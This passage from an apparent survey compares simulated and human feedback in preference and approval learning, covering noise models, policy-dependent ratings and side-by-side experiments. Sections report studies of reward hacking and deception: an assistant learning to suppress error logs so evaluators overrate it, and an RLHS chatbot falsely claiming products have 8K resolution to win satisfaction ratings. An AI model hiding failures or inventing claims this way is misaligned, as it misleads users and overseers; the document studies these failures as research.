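Researchers still commonly use B-Pref's list of errors, but with settings well beyond the original ones. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) raised the Mistake teacher's error rate to 30% and introduced an algorithm to handle the errors. The algorithm keeps labels that roughly agree with the current reward model, leaves out doubtful ones, and reverses any label to which the model gave less than a one-in-a-thousand chance. The table gives averages over five runs per setting.

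| Task and measure | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 30% wrong, twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, return | 909 | 806 | 493 | 741 |
| Quadruped, return | 484 | 400 | 117 | 301 |
| Button Press, success rate | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% | 80.0% |

Doubling the labels recovered much of the loss, as expected if random mistakes mainly reduce the amount of useful data. However, the results varied a lot between runs. The Quadruped average of 301 had a standard deviation of 184.

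The number of answers needed to identify the better clip rises steeply as the error rate approaches 50%. If a teacher with a 30% error rate judged the same pair repeatedly, the learner would need about 21 answers for the better clip's expected share to be two standard errors above half. At a 40% error rate, it would need about 96. Cheng and colleagues' algorithm receives far fewer answers to any one question, so it relies on the reward model to generalise from one pair to another.

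The algorithm filters out labels that disagree with the reward model's predictions, so it is suited to scattered mistakes. If a teacher consistently overrates fast movement, the reward model can learn to overrate it too. The wrong labels will then agree with the model's predictions, so the filter will keep them and may even remove the few correct ones.

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes up this weakness in the original list. It describes teachers whose errors depend on features of the behaviour, such as how large a feature is or how similar the two clips are, and uses them to test a denoising algorithm designed for uniform errors. It leaves better-suited algorithms, and studies of how often non-experts have such biases, to future work.

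*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts all five imperfections to a form of feedback closer to approval, in which a teacher watches a single clip and labels it good or bad depending on whether its score passes a threshold. This changes which errors matter. A harsh teacher who takes the same amount off every step will call more clips bad when there is a threshold, but gives the same answers as a lenient one in B-Pref, where the teacher compares two clips of equal length.

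A bias that depends only on the state also affects approval and clip comparisons differently. It cancels in approval training, because the agent chooses among actions in the same state. It usually doesn't cancel in comparisons, because the two clips pass through different states, and a teacher who dislikes one corner of the room will mark down whichever clip spends more time there. An algorithm's tolerance of errors in comparisons is therefore weak evidence that it will tolerate the same errors in approval, and vice versa.

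*Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) used simulated irrationalities to test a method that learns a range of skills from human labels. Performance on new tasks, with little or no further training, fell significantly when more than 50% of the feedback was wrong. Random errors in yes-or-no labels leave the majority correct until half the labels are wrong, so this tolerance is less impressive than it sounds. The same method might fail at a far lower error rate if the errors all favoured one skill.

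### When the model of the person is wrong

A simulated teacher is always an imperfect model of how people give feedback. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how much a small error in such a model matters when the learner uses demonstrations rather than ratings. The learner observes someone's actions, assumes a rule for how people choose actions given their goals, and infers the reward function that makes the observed actions most likely.

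Their first result is that, for any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. The squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible value.

In one example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and the learner observes a single choice. The learner assumes that people usually choose actions with higher rewards. The demonstrator does this too, except that under one set of goals, actions in a tiny window around the observed choice are a billion times more likely. If the window is 10⁻¹² wide, it holds only about a thousandth of the total probability, so the assumed and actual behaviour are nearly identical overall. Yet the observed choice is very strong evidence for those goals, and a learner whose model omits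 the window will miss this.

Hong and colleagues regard this construction as contrived, and they prove a more hopeful result under a further assumption, *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, once an increase in some reward parameter has made an action less attractive, increasing it further must not make the action attractive again. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × (average error in the human model)

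where c measures how strongly the assumption holds. The error in the human model is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. Under this assumption, improving the model of the person lowers the limit on the error in the inferred reward.

They also bound the model error for specific biases, including short-sightedness. Unlike B-Pref's Myopic teacher, who forgets the start of a clip, this demonstrator undervalues future rewards. If the learner assumes a discount factor γ₁ and the demonstrator uses γ₂, the average divergence is at most

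2|A| R_max |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9, this comes to 720, which is far too large to be a useful guarantee. The bound does show that the effect of the bias shrinks to nothing as the two discount factors come together.

Errors in the human model did less harm in the experiments than in the worst case. In three small grid worlds, Hong and colleagues made demonstrators increasingly short-sighted or overconfident about controlling their movements. Small errors in the learner's model of the human produced small errors in the inferred reward. They found the same pattern in a spacecraft-landing game, including with a policy trained to imitate ten human players. The inferred reward improved as they moved the learner's model from near-perfect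 play towards that policy.

These results offer only limited reassurance about errors in approval. Hong and colleagues could call their worst case unlikely because nothing in their process searches for the one action where the model fails, whereas reinforcement learning does search for such actions. If an approver rates 999 actions perfectly and badly overrates one, its average error may be small, but an agent that explores enough will still tend to find that action and repeat it.

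Opryshko and colleagues trained agents on a frozen reward model fitted to the initial data. These agents matched an agent trained on the true reward in five of seven tasks. But in a grid world with an unreliable supervisor, they learned to exploit the reward. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the predicted return rose far above what the robot could achieve, while its true performance collapsed.

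Their own method, MCVL, is the one that screens new experiences by simulating training with and without them. Its guarantees assume that the evaluator, which scores the two resulting policies, estimates each one's return to within ε of the true return for the intended task. Three consequences follow:

- The method rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε.
- It never rejects an experience that would raise the true return by more than 2ε.
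- Accepting an experience lowers the true return by at most 2ε, compared with leaving it out.

The factor of 2 appears because the evaluator may overrate one policy by ε and underrate the other by ε. Overrating both by the same amount doesn't affect the comparison, just as a state bias doesn't affect the choice between two actions. Opryshko and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel because the same frozen evaluator scores both policies from the same starting states.

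They also work out where ε comes from. The evaluator adds up predicted rewards for n steps and then uses an estimated action value for everything that follows. With an accurate simulation of the environment and enough trial runs,

ε ≤ ((1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)) ε_R + γⁿ ε_Q

where ε_R is the largest error in a predicted reward and ε_Q is the largest error in an action value. Let γ be 0.99, ε_R be 0.05 and ε_Q be 10. Looking ten steps ahead gives a bound of about 9.5, so the guarantee covers only experiences that would cost more than about 19 points of return. Looking 100 steps ahead lowers that threshold to about 14, which is still almost as much as a good episode of Unlock Door earns.

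The guarantee also applies to one experience at a time, so it does not rule out a long series of accepted experiences that each make the agent slightly worse.

Opryshko and colleagues tested how much the evaluator's initial quality matters in a box-moving game by varying how long the agent first trained in a version where it could not cheat. With no such training, MCVL did no better than an unprotected learner. After 100 steps, some runs avoided cheating. After 300 steps, all of them did, although most of those runs had not yet learned the best policy for the safe version. The evaluator did not have to be very accurate, as long as it ranked cheating below honest play. The researchers acknowledge that an evaluator that already values the wrong behaviour will let harmful experiences through.

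### What a robustness sweep can establish

Raising the error rate step by step measures how much of one kind of error an algorithm can tolerate in a given task with a given amount of feedback. Lee and colleagues changed one imperfection at a time to isolate its effect, and they acknowledge that a real person may not fit any single one. Their code allows combinations, which can be much worse than the separate results suggest.

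With a true gap of 1, an action bias of 0.9 towards the worse action is harmless on its own, because the better action is still rated higher. But the bias shrinks the apparent gap to 0.1, so if the ratings also have noise of standard deviation 5, the learner needs 20,000 ratings of each action, instead of 200, to get the standard error down to half the gap. Two biases of 0.6 towards the worse action would each pass a test alone but together would reverse the choice.

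The settings can also be hard to interpret. In B-Pref, β = 1 produces a different error rate in each task, because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change the task, but a teacher that picked the better of two clips 52% of the time would then pick it 73% of the time. An algorithm that performs well with the Stoc teacher in one task may therefore have had a much more accurate teacher than it would in another.

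A sweep over noise levels also cannot establish how often people make the simulated errors. Cheng and colleagues tested error rates up to 30%, but when five students without robotics training judged clips for them, nearly 40% of the labels disagreed with the scripted teacher. They say the difference between B-Pref's noise and real human noise needs further study. Farquhar and colleagues likewise chose the noise levels in their MONA sweep without measuring anyone's approval.

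An experimenter who doesn't know how people err could limit the error in each rating and search for the most harmful combination of errors within that limit. If the correct ratings of two actions differ by 1 and each error can be up to 0.6, random errors would often leave the better action ahead, but the search would lower its rating by 0.6 and raise the other's by 0.6, reversing the choice. An algorithm that passed this test would be safe with any supervisor whose errors stayed within the limit. But the test would probably be too strict, since it could fail algorithms that work well with every real supervisor they are likely to be used with.

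## How people's approval differs from a value function

The approver in Unlock Door is a trained network that never changes. It rates every query on the same scale, it sees the same view of the room as the agent, and nothing the agent does alters how it calculates a rating. Human trainers differ on all of these points. Most of the evidence for these differences comes from small games and grid worlds, and much of what researchers know about hidden information and manipulation comes from simulated people.

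### Ratings that change with the learner

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. Participants were first told whether their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and watched an example. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog detoured around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

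The researchers scripted all the dog's movements. For two episodes the dog behaved as described, and in the third it always took the alright route. Every participant therefore rated the same first step of the third episode, from the same square, and only the dog's behavior in the first two episodes differed.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the step | Median rating | Prediction if people compare with the dog's current behaviour | Prediction if people compare with the best behaviour |
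|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | Positive | Negative |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | About zero | Negative |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | Negative | Negative |

The ratings for bad dogs differed significantly from those for the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. If people rated by Q*, or any other fixed function of state and action, all three groups would have given similar ratings.

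MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that an advantage over the learner's current policy, Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), is a good model of human feedback, where V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under that policy. The result for alright dogs fits this model poorly. Their step was no better or worse than usual, so it should have received a rating near zero, but it got the lowest mean rating. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes feedback as a judgement of recent behaviour against the policy the trainer wants, which explains the punishment of alright dogs but not the praise for bad ones. Perhaps people praise an improvement and otherwise punish whatever falls short of the goal. Participants with an alright dog had also seen it make the same detour twice before and may have lost patience. The paper does not report how many people took part, and ratings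 within each group varied widely, so the change of sign is more informative than the exact means.

Whether this matters depends on the learning algorithm. Take a state with three actions worth 0, 5 and 10. The network's centred ratings would always be −5, 0 and 5. A trainer who rates by advantage over current behaviour would give these ratings instead:

| Action the agent nearly always takes | Rating of the worst action | Rating of the middle action | Rating of the best action |
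|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Middle | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Best | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The gaps between actions are the same in every row. At any one time, the trainer's changing standard is a state bias, which cancels in a policy-gradient update. But a learner that averages old and new ratings may compare an early +5 for the middle action with the 0 it now gets for the best one. Decoupled Q-learning without its correction had the same kind of confounding, although this case involves no tampering. The same correction should help, provided the gaps between actions stay fixed.

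MacGlashan and colleagues designed a policy-gradient algorithm for such trainers, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), and compared it with TAMER on a small wheeled robot. In one test they gave the robot many rapid rewards for staying still in front of a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. The robot then began to drive forward under TAMER, which treats each rating as an example of the action's value, so one small reward lowered its estimate for staying still. COACH instead makes an action more likely after any positive rating.

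Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can also behave suboptimally, even when trainers do give advantages. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges. An experiment with an unchanging approver would not expose TAMER's weakness, because the rating of staying still would never drop.

### Judging clips with nobody to teach

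*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives more support to the kind of approver that Uesato and colleagues built. The researchers taught people a delivery game on a 10×10 grid. A van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep and a little money for most other moves. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

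Most work on learning from comparisons, including B-Pref's simulated teachers, assumes that people prefer the clip with more reward in it. Knox and colleagues proposed that people prefer the clip with less *regret*, which measures how far its decisions fell short of the best ones:

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)], summed over the steps of the clip

In each of two example clips, a van makes two moves and receives a reward of −1 for each. It drives two squares towards its destination in the first clip and two squares away in the second. Both clips have a total reward of −2, but the first has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, because in the second the van wastes two moves and needs two more to get back to where it started.

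Regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did. Its average prediction error (cross-entropy loss) on choices held back from fitting was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that people's actual answers were typically given a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%, so even the better model left a great deal unexplained. Some of the remaining error was by design, since the researchers chose a task in which bad behaviour is easy to spot but the best route is hard to find. When they used the preferences to learn a reward function, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often with small sets of answers, while both models always did with large sets.

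Regret at a single step is the negative of the action's advantage under optimal play. The centred ratings in Unlock Door differ from that advantage only by a constant in each state, so the study supports their general shape as a model of approval, but not their precision, because people's choices were far noisier than a trained network's.

The dog experiment seems to support a different standard, the learner's current behaviour. But its participants were teaching a learner whose past behaviour they had seen, while people in the delivery study were judging clips with nobody to teach, so the two groups may well have used different standards. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can also judge either the quality of a decision or its outcome, which differ when a lottery ticket happens to win, and that training or interface design can push them towards one or the other.

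### Sparse, late and ambiguous signals

People leave most actions unrated. In *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), nine people trained a neural-network version of TAMER on the Atari game Bowling. Each trainer played two games, practised giving feedback for ten minutes, and then trained a fresh agent for fifteen minutes. The game ran at about 20 steps per second, and trainers gave feedback roughly once every 25 steps, so about 96% of steps received none.

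With around 1,000 of those signals per session, every agent at least matched its trainer's own score, and six of the nine beat it. An agent can outscore its trainer because someone who bowls badly can still recognise a good throw. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms learned nothing useful in the same fifteen minutes, and according to Warnell and colleagues they still fail at Bowling after 50 to 100 million steps, probably because the game awards points so rarely. The fifteen minutes don't include the time the researchers had already spent training the image-processing part of the network on frames from random play.

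A trainer who comments only occasionally chooses when to comment. If people comment mostly on the throws that matter, the timing of their comments carries information that a number attached to every step would not.

The timing of people's approval can also mislead. Trainers tended to wait until the pins had fallen, so their signals arrived two to four seconds, or 40 to 80 steps, after the throw or spin they were judging. Warnell and colleagues dealt with this by spreading each signal evenly over roughly the previous four seconds. They also tried a weighting from the original TAMER work, which puts less than 1% of its weight on actions more than two seconds old, but it gave worse results. The delay also fits poorly with the idea that approval is supposed to be a forecast of what an action will lead to, since these trainers tended to wait for the outcome before judging.

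Trainers often give less feedback as a session goes on, as they did in the 2008 Tetris experiment. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that they may be tired, or that they may be judging each action against the agent's current behaviour (policy dependence). If two actions are worth 0 and 10 and the agent picks the better one with probability p, that action's advantage over current behaviour is 10(1 − p), which falls from 5 at p = 0.5 to 1 at p = 0.9 and 0.1 at p = 0.99. Silence late in training would then mean that little is left to correct, whereas silence caused by fatigue would carry no information about the agent's behaviour. A policy-gradient learner can safely ignore silence, but a learner that recorded each silence as a rating of 0 would gradually lower its estimate of a correct action.

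People also use ratings for more than judging the last action. In a user study with a simulated robot, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found that people gave rewards partly to guide what the robot did next. When they changed the robot so that it could take guidance, it learned significantly better on several measures in a second study. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, also report that people used reward as guidance, and that they adjusted their teaching as they worked out how the learner behaved. People in this line of work also used praise and punishment asymmetrically.

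A learner acquires an action bias if it treats encouragement to take a future action as a rating of its current one. Suppose a robot is standing idle next to a door, where idling deserves a rating of 0 and stepping forward deserves 0.2. If its trainer gives +1 on 30% of the idle steps to encourage it to go through, idling averages 0.3, which is higher than the rating for stepping forward.

Generous feedback causes a different problem if the agent tries to maximise the sum of its ratings. If a trainer gives +2 for each step towards a goal and −1 for each step back, the agent can gain a point each time it steps forward and back again. MacGlashan and colleagues call such loops *positive reward cycles*. They cite earlier research that found them when learners treated human feedback as reward, including a 2015 paper by Mark Ho and others on whether people use reward and punishment as reinforcement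 or as communication. Myopic training removes the incentive to repeat these loops, as it does with the detour to the prize, so in this respect it suits human feedback better than ordinary reinforcement learning does.

A human trainer can also convey more with a number than the network can. In the robot experiments, the trainer could send +1, −1 or +4. The influence of a +1 or −1 halved about every half second, so these signals applied mainly to very recent actions. The influence of a +4 took almost four minutes to halve. The trainer first taught the robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then gave a +4 that reinforced the whole approach. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. COACH learned this and four other behaviours in under two minutes each, though the trainer was one of the researchers and knew exactly how the algorithm worked.

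### Raters who see only part of what happened

Unlike the approver in Unlock Door, people often see less than the agent does. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse an evaluator who compares two finished attempts at a task and sees only part of each, such as a log file. The evaluator forms a belief B about what really happened and tends to prefer the attempt with the higher expected return under that belief. If the learner wrongly assumes that the evaluator saw everything, and the same history always produces the same log, then with unlimited data it learns to maximise

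G_obs(h) = Σ B(h′ | O(h)) G(h′), summed over all possible histories h′

Here h is what actually happened, O(h) is the part the evaluator sees, and G is the true return.

Lang and colleagues prove that if this training selects a suboptimal policy over a truly optimal one, the selected policy must show *deceptive inflation*, *overjustification*, or both. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better than the optimal policy and causes the evaluator to overestimate it more. It shows overjustification if it reduces the evaluator's underestimates but earns a lower true return, like a student who spends a whole meeting proving that they did last week's work.

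The main example is an assistant that installs software and can add a command to suppress error messages. The installation works half the time. Success has a value of 6, failure −5 and not trying 0, and suppressing errors lowers the value by 1. A suppressed failure leaves the same blank log as not trying. A success looks the same with or without suppression, so the evaluator gives a success with suppressed errors the full 6 instead of 5.

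| Behaviour | True average return | Apparent return if the evaluator thinks a blank log is 50% likely to be a hidden failure | Apparent return at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with normal log | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Don't try | 0 | −3 | −5.4 |

The less suspicious evaluator teaches the agent to hide its errors. More suspicion solves this problem but can create another. When Lang and colleagues lowered the chance of a successful installation to 10% and kept the suspicion at 90%, the agent tried to install software it should have left alone, because an honest blank log looked like a cover-up to the evaluator.

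These evaluators were synthetic, so the experiments show what follows from partial information, not how often it misleads real people. Telling the learner what the evaluator believed led to the best behaviour in three of four test cases, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three to luck. They also note that an ideal reasoner who knew the agent's exact policy would give correct feedback on average without observing anything. Adjusting ratings to the learner, which looked like a defect in the dog experiment, could therefore compensate for missing information.

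A supervisor who rates proposed actions can disapprove of a command to suppress errors before it runs, whereas someone who reads the logs afterwards may not see that anything went wrong. This protection fails if the action is too technical for the supervisor to understand, or if earlier actions have already given the supervisor a false picture of the current state.

Uesato and colleagues expect decoupling to be difficult because people must rate actions the agent did not take, and in this light the difficulty looks serious. The Bowling trainers could not have watched the pins to judge such an action. The problem is worst early in training. With four equally likely actions, the action people are asked to rate matches the action taken only 25% of the time. If the agent chooses one of two actions 90% of the time, the match rate is 82%.

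A supervisor might forecast the results of most queried actions but wait to see the result when the queried action is the one the agent took. An action that produces a misleadingly good impression would then raise only its own rating, which makes it a self-aggrandising action of the kind decoupling cannot reliably handle. The obvious precaution is to collect each rating before the supervisor sees what the agent did, though this means people must forecast every time.

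### Raters whom the agent can persuade

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when an assistant learns from satisfaction ratings that its own words can influence. In the paper's shopping task, a chatbot based on the language model Llama-2-7B advises a customer who wants a product with a certain feature. The chatbot sees the full specifications of three products, while the customer has to ask about them. The customer then buys one or none, and rates the service.

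The researchers scored the purchase separately. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. A suitable product scores the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid, so paying $125 when the cheapest suitable one costs $100 scores 0.8.

When the chatbot trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while the true score fell below zero. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution and none of the three had it, but the trained chatbot claimed that two did. An honest answer would have led to no purchase and a score of 0, but it would have disappointed the customer at the end of the conversation. Liang and colleagues use the term *positive illusion* for this pattern of inventing or exaggerating good points and playing down bad ones. Training only on shopping also worsened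 the model's results on benchmarks for false statements, sycophancy and privacy.

A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and raters in this training, so a synthetic approver can be as easy to mislead as a human one. The approver in Unlock Door resists persuasion because it does not rely on the agent for facts, and a program that did would not have this protection.

Decoupling would probably not help either. The supervisor has to read a piece of advice to rate it, and reading it misleads them. Unlike the self-aggrandising action in the two-action task, misleading text would inflate its own rating on every query, whatever the agent did. Decoupled training would therefore favour it as strongly as ordinary training does.

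Liang and colleagues instead changed what the rater knows. In their method, a language model simulates what happens after the purchase, and the rater gives feedback only after seeing the result. The simulation does not depend on what the chatbot claimed, so a false claim about resolution no longer improves the rating. With this training, the true score rose along with satisfaction and ended above zero. The researchers also report that their method improved both outcomes and satisfaction for human users in an online study.

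This remedy conflicts with the advice from the MONA experiments, where ratings based on outcomes taught a model to hint at nationality. The two cases differ because a loan decision could score well thanks to information the model was supposed to leave out, whereas the simulated purchase shows whether the television has the feature the customer asked for. Waiting for outcomes protects raters from false promises, but it helps only if they see the outcome that matters.

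## Experiments that ran simulated and human feedback side by side

Several research groups have trained the same algorithm on a program's feedback and on people's feedback in the same task. This is the most direct way to test how much their differences matter. Most of the groups collected comparisons of short clips or written answers, not approval of single actions.

### Three kinds of agreement

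Simulated feedback may match human feedback in individual ratings, in which of two algorithms comes out better, or in the behaviour that training produces. It can match closely on one of these and poorly on another.

A person and a program can often disagree about which of two answers is better and still rank two algorithms in the same order. Suppose each picks the better answer 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of pairs, not much more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. If algorithm A actually beats a fixed rival on 80% of questions and algorithm B beats it on 60%, A's expected win rate under either judge is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%, and B's is 54%, so both judges rank A first.

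Simulated and human feedback can agree on most labels and still favor different algorithms. A program that never makes a mistake agrees 90% of the time with a person who errs at random on one pair in ten. Suppose that, with a budget of 300 labels, algorithm C gets one label for each of 300 pairs, while algorithm D gets three labels for each of 100 pairs and takes the majority answer. With the program, every label is right and C learns from three times as many pairs. With the person, 10% of C's labels are wrong, compared with 2.8% of D's majority answers. If the task tolerates no more than 5% wrong labels, C does better with the program and D does better with the person.

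The decoupled approval study mainly claims that one algorithm tampers less than another. Whether the simulated approver matches people on each rating matters little for this kind of claim, as long as people's ratings would lead to the same ranking of the algorithms and the same behaviour.

### Control tasks and Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on comparisons between clips one to two seconds long. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and picked the better clip in each pair, usually within three to five seconds. In parallel runs, a program picked the clip with the higher true reward.

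"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compared 700 human labels with 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic ones on eight simulated robot tasks. Human labels were usually only slightly less effective, ranging from half as effective per label to equally effective, depending on the task. On seven Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 human labels mostly did as well as or slightly worse than agents trained on the same number of synthetic labels, and often about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic labels.

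In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) repeated the comparison on nine games with a different learning algorithm, which started from recordings of an expert player. The agents received up to 6,800 labels, or about nine hours of labeling at 750 an hour. Human and synthetic labels produced similar results in most games. The table lists the clearest exceptions in both studies.

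| Study | Task | Labels that worked better | Researchers' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Ant, a four-legged robot | Human | The instructions asked people to prefer an upright robot |
| Christiano and colleagues | Enduro, a racing game | Human | People rewarded progress towards passing a car |
| Christiano and colleagues | Q\*bert | Synthetic | Short clips may be hard to judge |
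| Ibarz and colleagues | Beamrider | Human | People probably rewarded useful intermediate steps |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Breakout and Pong | Synthetic | People valued hitting the ball above scoring |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Montezuma's Revenge | Synthetic | People punished deaths and made labelling mistakes |

Most of these explanations involve *reward shaping*, or rewarding progress toward a goal before the agent reaches it. It helped in Enduro because an agent that moves at random seldom passes a car, so the synthetic rater had few successes to prefer. It did harm in Montezuma's Revenge, where the game does not deduct points for dying and agents trained on human labels became passive. In Pong and Breakout, agents sometimes benefited from dropping the ball because they could then make an easy hit when play restarted.

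The benefit of shaping also depends on the agent. In Enduro, with synthetic labels and no demonstrations, the agent that Christiano and colleagues used scored 0, whereas the one that Ibarz and colleagues used scored about 1,600. An agent that can learn to pass other cars on its own benefits less from shaping, and in the later study human feedback no longer had an advantage over synthetic labels.

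Ibarz and colleagues estimated that their annotators mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs. To measure the effect of such mistakes, they added errors to the synthetic labels at various rates. Error rates in that range made little difference in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes therefore explain part of why human feedback did worse than synthetic feedback in that game. They probably explain little of the gap in Breakout and Pong, where the learned reward favoured the wrong goal.

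In Q\*bert, the rewards learned from human and synthetic labels both matched the game score well over 1,000 steps. But within a 25-step clip, the reward learned from human labels did not reflect whether the agent had covered one tile or two.

Small differences between the synthetic and human results are hard to interpret in these experiments. Christiano and colleagues averaged their synthetic results over three or five runs but had only one run with human labels per task. In the experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, the program labelled new clips after every round of training, while people did so about every six hours, or once in twelve rounds. Both groups also judged the agents by the true reward or game score, which was the source of the synthetic labels. An agent that learned from people to avoid dying may have been closer to what those people wanted than its score reflects.

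A later study, *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), got the opposite result in Breakout. The researchers hired about 100 crowd workers with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics and used their comparisons to train agents on fixed sets of recorded play, with 2,000 labelled pairs per Atari game.

| Task | Synthetic labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing, score | 62.4 | 64.5 |
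| Breakout, score | 3.0 | 33.5 |
| Enduro, score | 189.5 | 191.5 |
| Pong, score | 18.5 | 18.6 |
| Q\*bert, score | 8,171 | 11,302 |
| Driving, success rate | 63% | 71% |

Crowd labels gave the higher average in all five games, but the gaps in Boxing, Enduro and Pong are smaller than the variation between the three training runs. The driving figure averages three scenarios, and nearly all of the advantage of human labels came from left turns (70% against 52%) and ordinary cruising (62% against 55%). Yuan and colleagues noticed that agents trained on human labels also drove more conservatively and followed the rules of the road, which the success rate does not measure.

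The crowd workers saw five worked examples for each task, and the researchers threw out labels from anyone who did too badly on a set of expert-checked pairs. On the left-turn task, this process raised agreement with expert labels to 98%. By contrast, the students who judged clips for Cheng and colleagues often disagreed with the scripted teacher. How well human feedback compares with a program's thus depends a good deal on how researchers recruit and instruct the people who give it.

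### A program that knew one way to win

Policy shaping is an unusually clean example of a method that researchers tested first with a synthetic teacher and then with people. Its feedback is also closer to approval than clip comparisons are, because the teacher labels single actions right or wrong.

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, introduced an algorithm called Advise. It assumes that each label is correct with probability C. If an action has received d more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a good action is

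Cᵈ / (Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ)

With C = 0.7 and d = 2, this is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. The agent multiplies this probability by the one it has learned from rewards, and chooses actions in proportion to the product.

The synthetic teacher was a table in which a person had marked the best action in every state of tiny versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. Griffith and colleagues could therefore vary how often the teacher gave feedback and how often it was right. They compared Advise with three other ways of using the labels, including two that Knox and Stone had found to work best. They measured how much more reward an agent collected over 300 games than an agent with no teacher, as a share of the maximum possible reward.

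With a correct label after every action, Advise gained 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, compared with 0.58 and 0.16 for the best rival method. When half the actions were labeled and 80% of the labels were correct, Advise gained 0.22 in Frogger, compared with 0.09 for the best rival, but only 0.13 in Pac-Man, where one rival gained 0.25. When only 55% of the labels were correct, all three rivals did worse in Pac-Man than an agent without a teacher, while Advise did about as well as that agent.

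In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues then tested the method with 26 volunteers, who watched recorded Pac-Man games and pressed one key for a good action and another for a bad one. A program rated the same actions, so neither it nor the volunteers could gain an advantage by seeing more informative situations. The program had learned one policy that always won, and it rated an action as good only if that policy would have taken it.

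The researchers expected human ratings to be useful but not as good as the program's. The table shows the agents' average score over 1,000 games of learning.

| Source of the ratings | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Program | 444 | 372 |
| People, with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People, with silence counting as approval | 447 | 371 |
| People, with silence counting as disapproval | 459 | 410 |

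Human ratings improved the score by 36 points on the first board and 59 on the second, while the program's ratings improved it by 18 on each. The confidence intervals are narrow because the training was repeated 30 times for each volunteer, so they understate how much the result might change with a different group of 26 people. The gaps are still large, given that the method's designers had previously seen it work only with a program.

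Cederborg and colleagues found in the ratings that the program marked good moves as bad because they belonged to a different winning strategy, whereas people approved of several strategies. The first experiment could not have revealed this problem, because Griffith and colleagues had left each state with only one best action. Where a state had more than one, they deducted 10 points from the reward for all but one, so that the teacher's single answer would be correct.

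The program in the second experiment came close to satisfying the accuracy assumption, since an agent that always followed its advice would win. That assumption allows an approver to give a good action a low rating as long as the action it rates highest is also good. This does no harm if the agent always follows the advice, but here the agent combined the advice with its own experience, and the program kept discouraging strategies that the agent was already learning. The approver in Unlock Door should not have this fault, because it gives two equally good routes about the same rating.

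The volunteers left an average of 30% of actions unrated. When they were told that the Pac-Man agent would treat silence as approval, their ratings became no more useful than the program's.

### When the source of feedback changes the ranking

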